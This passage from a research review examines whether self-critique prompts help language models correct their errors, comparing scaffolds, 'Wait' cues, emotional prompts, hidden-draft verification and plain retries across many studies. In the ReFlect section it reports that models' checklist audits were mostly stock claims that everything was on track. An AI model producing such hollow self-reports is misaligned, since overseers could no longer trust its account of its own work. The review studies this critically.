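A scaffold can narrow the search, even though it can't supply the answer. In *MAF*, Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave each type of error its own feedback module. For example, one module looked only for missing steps and another only for repetition. They reported relative improvements of up to 20 percent in mathematical reasoning and up to 18 percent in logical entailment, where the model has to show how a conclusion follows from given statements. The entailment result is more relevant here because every module for that task was a prompted language model, whereas the maths system included a code interpreter, which supplies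 an error signal.

In the same paper, Nathani's team found that when a single prompt named all the error types, the feedback was good for the first few and much worse for the rest. This is a concern for anyone who writes scaffolds, because most scaffolds are a single prompt. The team attributed the problem partly to the trouble models had with long texts in 2023, so newer models may handle a long checklist better.

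Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) took the idea further in *CyberCorrect* with a system that first classifies an error as a miscalculation, a gap in the logic or a false premise, and locates the step where it occurs. The system then gives the model a repair instruction for that type of error. For a miscalculation, the model has to redo the step and show each operation. They tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks of their own.

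| Method | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4 |
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2 |
| *Self-Refine* | 70.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification (described below) | 73.6 |
| *CyberCorrect* with generic repair prompts | 74.2 |
| *CyberCorrect* in full | 79.8 |

The full system beat "please reconsider" by 18.6 points, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of classifying errors by type. *CyberCorrect* also samples five solutions to see whether they agree, collects a confidence rating for each step, and returns to an earlier version when a revision seems to have made things worse. The closest test is an ablation that kept these features but replaced the repair instructions for each error type with generic ones. The score fell by 5.6 points, or about 25 of the 440 tasks, leaving the system 13 points ahead of "please reconsider".

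It is hard to attribute even the 5.6 points to naming the error type alone. The instructions that name the type also give the error's location, so a generic prompt that omits the type probably omits the location too. In one of the paper's examples, the model had added together a 20 percent discount and a subsequent 15 percent discount. The repair instruction explained that the second discount applies to the already reduced price, which is most of the solution and much more information than "this is an arithmetic error".

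The test also favoured the method, because Wu's team had GPT-4 generate tasks with planted errors of exactly the three types the system can diagnose. On two public question sets, where errors aren't sorted into these types, the system's lead over Chain-of-Verification shrank from 6.2 points to 3.2. The team also reports that its system makes fewer harmful revisions, but it counted these using the system's own error scores rather than the answer key, so the figure isn't an error introduction rate.

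Locating an error may matter more than identifying its type. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write their reasoning one step at a time, and selected the problems they got wrong. Each model then looked for its first mistake in two ways: by giving the number of the faulty step when its reasoning was shown as labelled steps, and by quoting the faulty passage when the same reasoning was shown as continuous text. In both conditions, the system discarded everything from the mistake onwards and had the model continue from there. The models corrected 34 percent more of the wrong solutions with labelled steps.

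The result is unusually well controlled because both conditions started from the same first answers. However, it concerns the structure of the answer, not the critique, and the models were told that each answer was wrong. Part of the advantage could also come from the reply format, since a quotation may not identify a step as exactly as a number does. When the models had to judge whether an answer was wrong, the method matched or beat others that regenerate the whole response.

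In contrast, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that hints about the location of an error made every model tested worse at correcting it. One possible reason for the conflict is that Samanta's system deletes the faulty text, whereas a model that only receives a hint may still have the whole flawed argument in its context.

### Checking without sight of the draft

A model that rereads its own mistake may repeat it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing what the model could see while it checked. Their method has four stages in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in it, answers those questions, and writes a final version. If the draft names politicians born in New York, one question might be where Hillary Clinton was born.

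In the simplest version, the model writes and answers the questions in response to a single prompt that includes the draft. In two other versions, it answers them without the draft, either all in one prompt or each in its own. The team used Llama 65B, an early open model.

| Task and measure | Draft only | Checks with draft in view | Draft hidden, questions together | Draft hidden, questions separate |
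|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata, share of names correct | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, share correct | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Factual questions with several answers, F1 score | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but only modestly on the last two. The two list tasks have just 56 and 55 questions, so the results are weak evidence for which of the two hidden versions is better. Much of the improvement came from deletion. On the Wikidata lists, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

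Asking about one fact at a time seems to be a large part of why the method works. Only about 17 percent of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70 percent of the individual checking questions correctly. Kamoi and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-correction by prompting works mainly on tasks with helpful properties, such as answers that split into parts. Unlike a list of names, a proof usually doesn't split easily.

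For the biographies, Dhuliawala's team also added an explicit step in which the model compares each checked fact with the draft and marks any inconsistency. This raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4, a bigger gain than hiding the draft had produced. The comparison effectively tests the addition of one named step, and it is probably the most favourable result for this view in the early literature. However, the step required an extra model call for every question, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation. The study also didn't test a generic reflection prompt, so we don't know how much of the total improvement "reconsider" would have achieved.

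The wording of the questions mattered too, but apparently only when the draft was hidden. On the category lists, open questions ("Where was she born?") and yes-or-no questions both scored 0.15 with the draft in view. With the draft hidden, open questions scored 0.22 and yes-or-no questions 0.19. If that holds up on larger samples, two developers could test the same wording and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they hid the draft. This is also a problem for the ordinary scaffold, which sits in the same conversation as the draft. Only the program that makes the calls can separate the two, however the steps are worded.

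Another way to get a fresh check is to work backwards. Wu et al., in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Minimal Effort*, hide a key fact in the question, supply the model's answer, and have the model recover the fact. If a problem says that Ann had 3 apples and bought 4 more, and asks for the total, the check hides the 3, supplies the model's total, and asks how many apples Ann had at first. An answer other than 3 suggests that the total is wrong. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this method beat a generic self-correction method by 14.1 points on arithmetic and 9.6 on commonsense reasoning. But generic self-correction often lowers that model's accuracy, so some of the margin comes from avoiding that loss.

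### Revising only when a check finds a fault

A step can exist solely to avoid harm. An early prompt of this kind, in *Confidence Matters* (2024), has the model answer twice and keep its answer if the two replies match. A further prompt has the model decide between them only if they differ.

How well a gate like this works depends on how the model checks the answer. *S²R* (2025), which trains models to check their own work, had a small Llama model check answers to competition maths problems either by solving the problem again or by trying to confirm the existing answer without solving it. Solving again accepted 87 percent of right answers and caught 67 percent of wrong ones, while confirming accepted 77 percent of right answers and caught 78 percent of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, confirming would catch 22 more mistakes than solving again, but it would wrongly flag about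 182 right answers instead of about 102. Solving again is probably the better gate at that level of first accuracy. The paper also reports that models tended to solve the problem again even when the prompt ruled it out, so naming a step in the prompt does not guarantee that the model carries it out.

The clearest evidence that a gate can work comes from *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026), in which seven models repeatedly revised their answers to school maths, competition maths and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Models with an error introduction rate above about 0.5 percent, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Below that rate, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level.

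They then required the models to verify an answer before revising it. In GPT-4o-mini, this cut the error introduction rate from 2 percent to 0 and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001, in a test that counts the questions on which the two procedures had different results). Verification changed almost nothing in models that already changed few right answers to wrong ones.

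The reported loss of 6.2 points is about what a 2 percent rate would produce over several rounds of revision. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, an earlier version of the paper, defines the rate per round. If a model starts at 90 percent accuracy, changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones in each round and corrects none of its wrong answers, it loses about 7 points in four rounds. A single round at that rate could lower accuracy by at most 2 points.

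This result supports the view that a specific step can matter. The effect appeared in a model that was damaging its own answers and was nearly absent in models that weren't, as one would expect if the step works by preventing damage. That difference would be hard to explain if any extra reflection helped every model equally.

This result doesn't support scaffolds in general, because Liu and Meng tested only one step, and that step helps only when revision would otherwise do damage. The gain of 0.2 points is two answers in a thousand, so a developer who stopped at GPT-4o-mini's first answer would have had nearly the same accuracy at a fraction of the cost. An instruction never to change an answer would also have brought the error introduction rate to zero, so the result can't show whether the model found out which answers were right or just became reluctant to revise. It also gives no reason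 to think that restating the claim or listing objections would help. Liu and Meng think a prompt can stop revision from doing harm, but that real improvement needs a higher error correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

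## The view that any structured prompt to reflect works as well

A language model's training text contains many examples of people finding and fixing mistakes. If the model has learned from them how to check an answer, a self-critique prompt only has to switch it from continuing what it has written, as it normally would, to checking it. On this view, listing the steps adds nothing because the model already knows them. Any other structured request to look again would work about as well as "List reasons it may be wrong", much as common-factors theorists expect one credible therapy to do about as well as another.

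If this view is right, a model should catch a mistake in one setting and miss the same mistake in another, and a very small cue should remove most of the difference. A scaffold should also work just as well with only its headings as with its full instructions.

### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for mistakes that models correct in a user's text but not in their own. In one version of each test, the user asks a question, such as what 1 + 1 is, and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, as though the model had generated it, and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but stops without correcting the mistake in its own reply. Because the question and the mistake are identical in both versions, a model that corrects only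 the user's mistake has the knowledge it needs to correct its own.

Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's mistake but 28 percent of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65 percent. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that answer without reasoning first. The mistakes included off-by-one errors on trivial questions, errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into school maths solutions, and real errors that language models had made on harder problems.

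Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the mistake, which cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent, about level with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The word names no step and gives no hint about where the mistake is, so the improvement is hard to explain if a prompt works because of its specific steps. If one word is enough, a prompt to reflect doesn't need any structure, which goes further than the view that any structured prompt works as well.

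A training experiment also suggests that models already have the ability to correct themselves. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words like "Wait" or "Hmm", because people prefer polished answers. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, which often correct themselves, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. The model improved on maths problems even though more than 98 percent of the examples were unrelated to maths, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new maths.

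### What planted mistakes leave out

Planting the mistakes lets Tsui separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, but it means the 64.5 percent doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's mistakes. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Tsui treats this as a lower bound, since a model might catch others with a different cue. Still, the test shows an unused ability for at most about one in nine of these mistakes, and the rest may be beyond the model.

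A model can also check its work and still repeat its mistake. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised every model's pass rate on an open-ended task, but 85 percent of 567 attempts repeated the model's original type of failure. A prompt that only gets the model to check its work can't do much about these repeated mistakes.

Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains a mistake, so the results measure the error correction rate, *c*, but not the error introduction rate, *e*. They therefore can't show whether "Wait" would meet the break-even condition on a mix of right and wrong answers.

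The blind spot also mainly affects models that answer directly. Tsui found little or none in reasoning models, some of which corrected their own mistakes slightly more often than a user's. Reasoning models may already correct themselves without being prompted, in which case any self-critique prompt would help them less.

### Reflection cues, neutral symbols and "Answer"

Besides suggesting a problem, "Wait" stops the model from ending its reply, so the benefit might come from writing more, whether or not the extra text is a review. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) partly test this in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*. They gave two small models school maths problems, each followed by a faulty solution from another source and then a single word or symbol. Some of the words prompt the model to reconsider, others, such as "Answer", prompt it to give its result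 at once, and symbols such as "#" and "%" carry no instruction.

| Text after the faulty solution | Qwen2.5-3B, % correct | Gemma3-4B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 47 | 68 |
| "Wait" | 36 | 59 |
| "Check" | 36 | 54 |
| Neutral symbols, average of three | 30 | 34 |
| "Answer", "Result" and "Output", average | 5 | 15 |

The reflection cues did best, but on Qwen, continuing in any way produced most of their gain over answering at once. The scoring exaggerates the benefit of continuing, because Chang's team counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, and longer replies contain more numbers.

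The researchers also tested words that nobody had proposed as reflection cues. On Qwen, "Then" scored 46 percent and "Additionally" 44, both well above "Wait". On Gemma, "Furthermore" scored 59, level with "Wait". These words open a new sentence but don't instruct the model to check its work, and the model apparently often finds the mistake while writing that sentence. "Verify", which is an instruction to check, scored only 38 percent on Qwen and 53 on Gemma.

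So the cues are not strictly interchangeable. On Gemma, "Oops" reached 70 percent and "Validate" 49, a difference large enough to matter to any developer. But the differences don't depend on whether the word names a checking step, which is what a scaffold's author would care about. The two models were also small and were correcting someone else's mistakes, so the ranking of the words may not carry over to a larger model that reviews its own answer.

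Chang's team found some direct evidence for a switch inside the models. They averaged the models' internal activations after reflection cues and after answer-now words, and took the difference as a direction. Pushing the activations along it generally raised accuracy, although less than writing the cue did, and pushing them the other way lowered accuracy by more. Tsui found a different direction, which separates a model's own text from a user's. Pushing the activations towards the user's side made models correct more of their own mistakes, but adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along that direction. There are probably at least two ways to start a model checking, which weakens the case for a single switch but not the claim that many different prompts can work.

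Wording seems to matter less in whole prompts than in single-word ones. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) tested ten paraphrases of a reflection prompt on four versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Results varied little across the paraphrases, with standard deviations of at most 3.1 percentage points, and replacing the opening words of the reflection with a neutral continuation changed them by at most 0.8 points. Keeping the model's faulty reasoning in view had a much larger effect. It reduced the share of its natural mistakes that the model corrected by 18 to 26 percentage points, compared with giving it only the prompt. This fits the gains that Dhuliawala's team got from hiding the draft. However, the ten paraphrases all made the same request, so they don't show whether a different set of steps would change the results.

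### A coding skill without its instructions

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) reports the closest published counterpart to a dismantling trial. The treatment was a coding "skill", a block of instructions that a developer loads before giving the model a task. This skill draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their own theories. It instructs the model to state a hypothesis about the program it has to write, design severe tests of that hypothesis, quantify the severity of the tests and the riskiness of its predictions, and revise before it answers.

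İşcan compared the full skill with no skill and with two controls. The labels-only control kept the Popperian headings but removed the procedure beneath them. The length-matched placebo was a list of good programming practices with nothing from Popper in it. İşcan scored the resulting programs on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 764 automatic tests each, and publicly recorded the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data.

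The main test used Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model so small that it had plenty of room to improve. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and İşcan counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, wrote one program per problem.

| Prompt | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 34.8 | 95.1 |
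| Full skill | 56.7 | 95.7 |
| Labels only | 56.7 | 95.7 |
| Length-matched placebo | 54.3 | 96.9 |

The small model solved 93 problems with the full skill and 93 with the bare headings, though with each it solved 12 that it missed with the other. With the placebo, it solved 89. İşcan had predicted that the full skill would beat the placebo by at least 5 points. It didn't, although the sample is too small to rule out a true difference of that size. The model did far better with any of the three prompts than with no skill, so the comparison could detect a large effect, but the detailed procedure did not visibly contribute to it.

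The results for Sonnet are much less informative. Without the skill, it failed only eight of 163 problems (İşcan left out one with a faulty test), so even a perfect score would have fallen just short of the 5-point improvement İşcan had set as the threshold. The "no skill" condition may also have included some scaffolding, because it ran inside Claude Code, a programming tool that may add its own instructions. In an early pilot, the full skill scored 14 points higher, but the pilot had only seven problems, so the difference was a single problem.

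A separate stage of the study could have made the procedure look essential. İşcan had Sonnet mark answers to three design cases on a 20-point scale, without telling it which prompt had produced each answer. The average mark was 4.6 with no skill and 9.1 with headings only. Adding a numbered procedure raised it to 13.2, and the full skill reached 14.4. But the same judge gave 10 out of 20 for substance to a dummy answer that contained the headings about severity and no code or procedure. The cases were different from the programming problems, so the two stages don't directly contradict each other. Many developers rely on such judges, though, and one who relied on this judge would have concluded that the steps mattered.

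### Best of eight rewards variety

The best-of-eight score is generous in a particular way. If each program passes with probability *p*, and the eight attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

If each program has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of eight independent programs works is 34 percent. If the model wrote the same program eight times, that chance would be 5 percent. A prompt can therefore raise the score a lot by making the attempts more varied, without making any one of them more likely to work. A user who receives a single program doesn't benefit from that variety unless something, such as a set of tests, picks out the program that works.

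In İşcan's results, the average pass rate is only loosely related to the share of problems solved within eight attempts. Under the full skill, programs passed 24.9 percent of the time on average. Eight independent attempts at that rate would solve about 90 percent of the problems, but the model solved 56.7 percent because it tends to succeed and fail on the same problems each time. Labels-only could have reached the same 56.7 percent with weaker programs that varied more, or with better ones that varied less.

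Single-attempt pass rates would settle this, but İşcan measured them only with no skill and with the full skill. When the model wrote its single most predictable program instead of sampling, the full skill raised the pass rate from 5.5 percent to 37.2 percent. The improvement was larger than in best-of-eight, but nobody knows how much of it the headings or the placebo would have produced.

Some of the lift may come from replies that are easier to grade rather than from better programming. The grading program has to find the right function in the model's reply before it can test it. The labels-only control kept the skill's headings and its instructions about the form of the output. If those instructions led a very small model to write complete functions in a form the grader could extract, they would have raised the score, just as a fixed answer line can raise a measured correction rate.

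### Structured guidance or reflection

İşcan also tested whether the small model could judge its own work. The model used a rubric based on the same Popperian ideas to rate the eight programs it had written under the full skill. The program it rated highest passed 25.6 percent of the time, and one drawn at random passed 26.8 percent of the time, so the ratings were no better than chance. Always taking the most predictable program would have given a pass rate of 37.2 percent.

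In 60 percent of cases, the model gave its top rating to the program in one particular position on the list. It may have favored that position, but the programs always appeared in the same order, so İşcan could not separate the effect of position from that of the programs usually listed there.

This result counts against the view that a prompt activates a model's ability to check its work, at least for this model. The scaffolds helped it a lot, yet it could not tell its working programs from its broken ones, so the scaffolds probably didn't help by making it notice its mistakes. However, rating eight programs side by side is a different and perhaps harder task than reviewing one draft, and a larger model might manage both.

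The placebo result supports the same conclusion. A medical placebo lacks the ingredient that is supposed to work, but this one was a list of good programming practices, which do help programmers. It was a placebo only in that it left out Popper's ideas. Its near-tie with the full skill is therefore more like a near-tie between two credible therapies than one between a drug and a sugar pill.

İşcan's study therefore supports the claim that *any structured guidance* helps a weak model write programs, which is broader than the claim about reflection. The guidance could help by making the model plan, consider unusual inputs or lay out its answer properly before it has anything to reflect on. Showing that reflection itself helps would require testing a prompt that asks for a second look and gives no other guidance, which the study didn't do. The study also has no saved first answers, because the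 skill acts while the model writes its program, so it can't show how many right answers reflection broke or how many wrong ones it fixed.

If a developer's self-critique scaffold helps because of the guidance it gives, that guidance belongs in the first prompt, as in Huang's constrained-writing test. Moving it there would lose the benefit if the improvement comes from reflection instead.

### Emotional and neutral wording

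*HEART* (Pinto, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tone of a prompt to reflect matters, which counts against the view that any such prompt works as well as another. When a model answers wrongly, the method replies with emotional remarks, which range from warm encouragement to fury and disgust, and it alternates between positive and negative emotions from round to round. Each round uses ten remarks to collect ten new answers. A verifier with access to the correct answer checks them, and the process stops when one is right or after four rounds.

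A later version of the paper compares this method with plainer prompts, giving both the same number of attempts and the same verifier. These are its results for Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam (a broad set of very hard questions), GPQA (science questions), and AIME (a mathematics competition).

| Prompt | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | GPQA (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no revision | 12.0 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
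| "Wait" | 49.4 | 84.8 | 79.2 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 46.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Self-reflection prompts | 48.4 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Emotional remarks | 58.9 | 90.2 | 83.3 |

The three plainer approaches are close to interchangeable. The self-reflection prompts range from "Are you sure?" to a request to assume the answer is wrong and work out the most likely reasons. That request is close to the second step of the scaffold in the Rome example. As a group, the self-reflection prompts did not beat "Wait" by more than the run-to-run variation. The AIME test had only 24 problems, so its 4-point gap amounts to one problem.

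The emotional remarks had a clear lead on Humanity's Last Exam and a smaller one on GPQA. To test whether emotion was responsible, Pinto's team wrote neutral versions of all 30 remarks, meant to keep the instruction without the emotion. The emotional versions did better than the neutral ones on Humanity's Last Exam, but there was little difference on GPQA.

The neutral versions removed not only the emotion but also most of the direct statements that the answer was bad. One sad remark says the response "wasn't quite what I was hoping for" and asks for another look, while its neutral counterpart is just "Could you please take another look?" Nearly all the emotional remarks say the answer was bad, but only four of the 30 neutral ones say outright that it fell short, though others, such as "Correct this now", imply it. This information is always true because the method sends a remark only after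 a wrong answer. The comparison therefore mixes emotion with a clearer error signal, and the error signal may be what helped.

The neutral versions are also more alike than the frightened remarks they replace. Two of the five are "Correct this" and "Please correct this", and near-identical prompts will tend to produce near-identical answers. When a verifier picks the best of ten attempts, more varied prompts would have an advantage even if emotion had no effect, for the same reason that varied samples do in best-of-eight.

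Framing may still matter. The emotional remarks' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is large enough to justify a better-controlled test, in which neutral remarks report the mistake just as plainly and vary just as much. The advantage is much less dependable without the verifier. When Pinto's team had a language model merge the candidate answers without knowing which were right, the emotional remarks did better than all three plainer approaches in only 8 of 16 comparisons across four models and four sets of questions.

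## The view that the gain comes from another attempt or an error signal

In the third view, the gain from self-critique comes from the extra attempt and any error signal the model receives. If so, a model given the same number of attempts and the same error signals should do about as well without writing a critique.

### What a second attempt can do by itself

Suppose each attempt at a question has a 60 percent chance of being right, regardless of earlier attempts. If a second attempt replaces the first, accuracy stays at 60 percent, because the model loses as many right answers as it gains. If someone with the answer key requests a second attempt only after a wrong answer, accuracy rises to 84 percent. Without the key, a developer who takes the majority answer from three attempts gets about 65 percent, or more if the wrong answers differ from one another.

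An extra attempt therefore helps only if something chooses between the answers, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a vote. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its own judgement to choose with. If that judgement is poor, revision without an error signal should gain little, and a vote over the same number of attempts should do better. When the model does get an error signal, a bare "that was wrong, try again" should produce most of the improvement that a detailed reflection would.

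### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues, whose retest of *Self-Refine* appears above, ran the best-known test of this view in 2023. The model answered, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop, as earlier studies that reported large gains had done, and they ran the other version without the key.

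| Model and questions | First answer (%) | After revision, key decides when to stop (%) | After revision, no key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, facts from several sources | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, facts from several sources | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

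Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every case where it had risen with the key. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply on the commonsense questions, probably because the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them. The GPT-4 figures come from only 100 or 200 questions per set, so its 2-point loss on commonsense is a difference of four questions.

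The team also replaced the model's revisions with random guesses, still using the answer key to decide when to stop. Each commonsense question has five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four, and two guesses find the right one half the time. Most of the gain from self-correction therefore came from the answer key, since guessing would raise GPT-3.5 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 it reached by self-correction, and GPT-4 to 91.0 percent, well above its 85.5.

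On school maths, several different feedback prompts gave similar results, and none of them helped. This suggests that wording matters little, though only in that setting.

The test with equal numbers of responses compared majority voting with debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On school maths, a single answer scored 76.7 percent. Debate scored 83.2 percent with six responses and 83.0 with nine, while a majority vote scored 85.3 and 88.2. The researchers didn't run the same test on a model that revises alone, but their figures allow a rough comparison. A vote over three responses gained 5.8 points, while a round of self-correction, which also takes three calls, lost 0.8. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

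### Later studies without an error signal

Some newer models become more accurate when they revise, as o3-mini did in Liu and Meng's experiments. The question is whether reflection causes the improvement.

Some apparent gains are only the format repairs described earlier. *The Calibration Floor* found that these repairs dominated the measured effect of revision in models of up to 12 billion parameters and, provisionally, in a much larger model. The study also reran a published protocol word for word and did not reproduce its gain.

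*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), which is unrelated to Liu and Meng's similarly titled paper, is more favourable to reflection. Revision improved results on tasks with explicit constraints, on complex reasoning and in word games, most consistently where answers are easy to verify. Blindly replacing the first answer with a second wouldn't produce such a gain. The most likely explanation is that the models could tell some of their bad answers from their good ones, which is plausible when checking an answer takes less skill than writing it. But the study didn't compare revision with sampling or voting, so using the same computation for extra votes might have improved results more.

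Developers can also combine resampling with self-critique. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers, has the model criticise and repair each one, and then takes a vote. A fair comparison would be a vote over more unrepaired answers, using the same amount of compute.

There is less evidence on the strongest current models. Zhang, for example, tested open models of up to 123 billion parameters on three benchmarks, but no commercial frontier models.

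### A checklist every three steps

*ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) reports a pilot study that tests a structured scaffold more directly. Two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, worked through long problems in six areas, including competition maths, logic puzzles, household planning and financial tables. In the first condition they answered directly. In the second they used ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. In the third they used ReAct and paused every three steps to audit their work under five headings: state, consistency, assumptions, direction and decision.

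The audit did not beat direct answering in any area of the published results. According to the paper's text, it did not beat ReAct in any area either, but the paper's table shows the audit ahead of ReAct on two of the household planning scores. Each model was tested on ten problems per area, so those two exceptions and most of the audit's deficits mean little individually.

The content of the audits is more informative than the scores. Of 100 audit passages from Qwen, 90 were stock affirmations that everything was consistent and on track. An audit changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's. The audits also caused problems for Llama, which fell into repetition loops in 23 percent of its runs and ran out of space before finishing in 25 percent.

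This is good evidence that a checklist can make a model appear to review its work without really doing so. It is weaker evidence about what a real review would achieve, because 85 percent of Llama's runs contained no proper audit. The Japanese student trial had a similar problem, because its app may never have taught the skills in question.

Fan Huang then moved the checking from the model to ordinary code. The code chose a tool for each problem and, for some kinds of problem, rejected malformed answers and requested another attempt. Across six models, success rose by 7 to 29 points over direct answering. This fits the view that outside checks matter more than self-critique, but the system also gave the models calculators and other tools, which would have helped without any checking.

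### Eight kinds of reflection written with the answer in view

Renze and Guven's *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) seems at first to provide strong evidence for detailed reflection. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams. For each wrong answer, the researchers showed the model the correct answer and had it write several kinds of reflection on its mistake. They then removed the answer from the reflections and gave the model one kind, or a combination, for a second attempt. GPT-4 answered 78.6 percent of the questions correctly on its first attempt, which left 214 to retry.

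| Help on the second attempt | GPT-4's final accuracy (%) | Missed questions recovered, of 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the message that it had been wrong | 82.7 | 41 |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2 | 46 |
| General advice | 84.0 | 54 |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9 | 63 |
| Explanation of the mistake | 87.6 | 90 |
| Worked solution | 92.5 | 139 |
| All the reflections together | 93.2 | 146 |
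| All the reflections, answer not blanked out | 97.1 | 185 |

The more a reflection could reveal about the correct answer, the more it helped. A worked solution with its last line blanked out often leaves the model little to solve, and Renze and Guven acknowledge that such reflections indirectly guide it to the answer. Keywords and general advice reveal the least. Compared with the bare message, keywords helped the model correct only 5 more answers, and general advice only 13 more. Even these reflections were written by a model that had seen the correct answer, so a model reviewing its own work without it would probably do worse.

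With the bare message, GPT-4 recovered only 41 of the 214 questions, which is also a weak result. The AQuA maths questions and the law-school exams have five options and the rest have four, so picking at random among the remaining options would have recovered about 61. But the published prompt for the second attempt doesn't restate the model's first choice, so the model had nothing to rule out. A random guess among all the options would have recovered about 48. It isn't surprising that GPT-4 did no better than that, since it had already favoured a wrong option on these questions.

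The study also comes close to separating the effect of the error signal from that of the extra attempt. Renze and Guven set the sampling temperature to zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt. A second attempt with an unchanged prompt would therefore have recovered almost nothing, so most of the 41 recoveries must come from the added message.

Results for other models varied. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 75.1 percent to 81.3 percent when told only that its answer was wrong, and to 81.5 percent with all the reflections together, so nearly all of its gain came from the error message. Claude 3 Opus rose from 79.2 percent to 84.9 percent with the message and to 94.7 percent with all the reflections, a pattern similar to GPT-4's.

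None of these figures measures how often a retry turns a right answer wrong, because only wrong answers got a second attempt. If a developer applied the bare retry to all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers, it would raise the score only if it broke fewer than 41 of the 786 right ones, an error introduction rate of 5.2 percent. Telling a model that its right answers are wrong could easily break more than that. The design also makes the reported significance (*p* < 0.001 for every kind of reflection) less impressive. Because no right answer could be lost, correcting 13 of the 214 wrong ones would have been enough to reach that level.

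*Illusions of reflection* adapted this design to an open-ended task, in which eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented or found trick questions for a psychological test. A plain retry did about as well as a retry with keywords or instructions. Retries with explanations did better overall, by roughly one extra valid item, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models taken individually. As mentioned earlier, the models repeated the original type of failure 85 percent of the time. The rate expected by chance was about 75 percent, so reflection did not help the models avoid the mistake they had just examined.

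### The failed program against a fresh start

Programming offers a cleaner test because a developer can run a program and see whether it fails. İşcan's earlier paper, *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, compared prompts for writing the initial program. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) examined what to show a model after its program fails.

The study used three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. İşcan selected 290 failed units. Each unit paired a model with a Python problem for which none of the model's eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. The model then wrote four more programs per unit under each of five conditions. A unit counted as solved if any of the four passed both the public tests and a second set that never appeared in a prompt.

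| What the model saw besides the problem | Units solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and a placebo list of general requirements | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The failed tests appeared as up to six bullet points, each giving an input and the correct output. The placebo kept the same failed program, layout and number of bullet points, but its bullets contained nothing specific to the problem.

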